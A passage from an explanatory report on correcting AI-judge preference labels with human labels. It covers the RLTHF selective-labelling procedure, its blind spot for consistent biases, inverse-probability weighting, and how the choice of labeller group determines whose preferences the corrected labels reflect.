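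The probes averaged 72.1% across eight benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for the verdicts. On HH-RLHF, though, the probes scored 55.5%, slightly below the verdicts' 58.2%. A probe also can't recover human preferences from a judge alone, because it needs human labels to learn which internal patterns to use.

### Sending selected pairs to people

The limits proved by Dorner's team apply to random samples. Builders may be able to save more by asking people only about the pairs where the judge is probably wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a procedure of this kind at Microsoft:

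1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from its labels.
2. A program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's label.
3. Where the scores contradict the label most strongly, the program reverses it without asking anyone. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking.
4. A new reward model learns from the human labels and the best-supported AI labels. The human labels appear several times so that the AI labels don't swamp them. The process then repeats.

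After people had labelled 6% of HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy on separate test pairs reached 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o's own labels. After people had labelled 7% of the summary dataset, it reached 88.0%, compared with 78.8%. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs produced much smaller gains.

These accuracies are surprisingly high. In Wu's experiment, new participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs, and random errors in the test labels should prevent any model from reaching 90%. The Microsoft team took its human labels from the datasets instead of asking new people, and its pairs may have had clearer answers than Wu's.

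The team also trained student models with DPO on the resulting labels. On HH-RLHF, the student beat its starting model in 58.1% of comparisons, ahead of students trained entirely on human labels (55.7%) or AI labels (49.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so the lead over human labels may only mean that the student's answers were closer to the kind Claude tends to pick.

The procedure is probably better at finding isolated errors than consistent biases. If GPT-4o labels one short answer as the winner by mistake, that label conflicts with the pattern in the others and ends up near the bottom of the ranking. If GPT-4o always picks the longer answer, the reward model learns the same bias. Its scores then strongly support the biased labels, so people rarely see those pairs. The researchers have people check a few of the best-supported labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the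 data. Such a check would reveal a gross misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss a moderate bias.

Selecting pairs in this way also means that the average is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. A builder can keep that guarantee by choosing difficult pairs more often but still at random, with known probabilities, and weighting each human label by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection. If difficult pairs have a 20% chance of selection and the others 2%, each label on a difficult pair counts 5 times and each of the others counts 50 times. Random selection also ensures that people see some of the pairs on which the judge seems most reliable.

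### Whose preferences the correction recovers

In all of these methods, g belongs to whoever supplied the reference labels. When Xia's team used Haiku 5.5 in place of people, debiased DPO moved the students towards Haiku's preferences, and the mathematics was the same as with human labels. A sample of labels from forty contractors would have recovered the contractors' preferences, and a sample of Arena votes would have recovered those of Arena's users.

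The makeup of the sample can decide which response the corrected labels favour. Suppose that, for the earlier question about a job abroad, 70% of people in one group prefer the career response but only 20% in another group do. A sample of 300 people from the first group and 100 from the second gives a g of 57.5%, so the corrected labels favour the career response. With 100 from the first group and 300 from the second, g is 32.5% and the corrected labels favour the family response, even though the judge and its original labels are the same.

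Averaging also hides how people disagree. A g of 50% could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that half the population firmly prefers each response. If each person labels a pair once and the dataset doesn't record who they are, even unlimited human labels can't distinguish these cases. The argument about g̃ and g applies here too, because many different sets of individual preferences produce the same g. Asking the same people again would help separate indifference from firm disagreement. It would also show how many labels come from people with no settled view, a problem Ghafouri and colleagues found to be common on questions of value.

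A builder who records each labeller's group can correct the AI labels separately for each group, but small groups then have very few human labels. If a group supplies 40 of the 400 human labels, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.08 on an evenly divided question. AI labels can reduce this error only to the extent that the judge's choices correlate with the group's, so they help least with the groups whose preferences the judge predicts worst.

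The builder must also decide how much each group counts in the final labels. They could weight groups by their share of the population, by their share of users, or by how much the answer affects them, and each weighting can produce a different winner. Neither AI nor human preference labels contain the information needed to choose between them.
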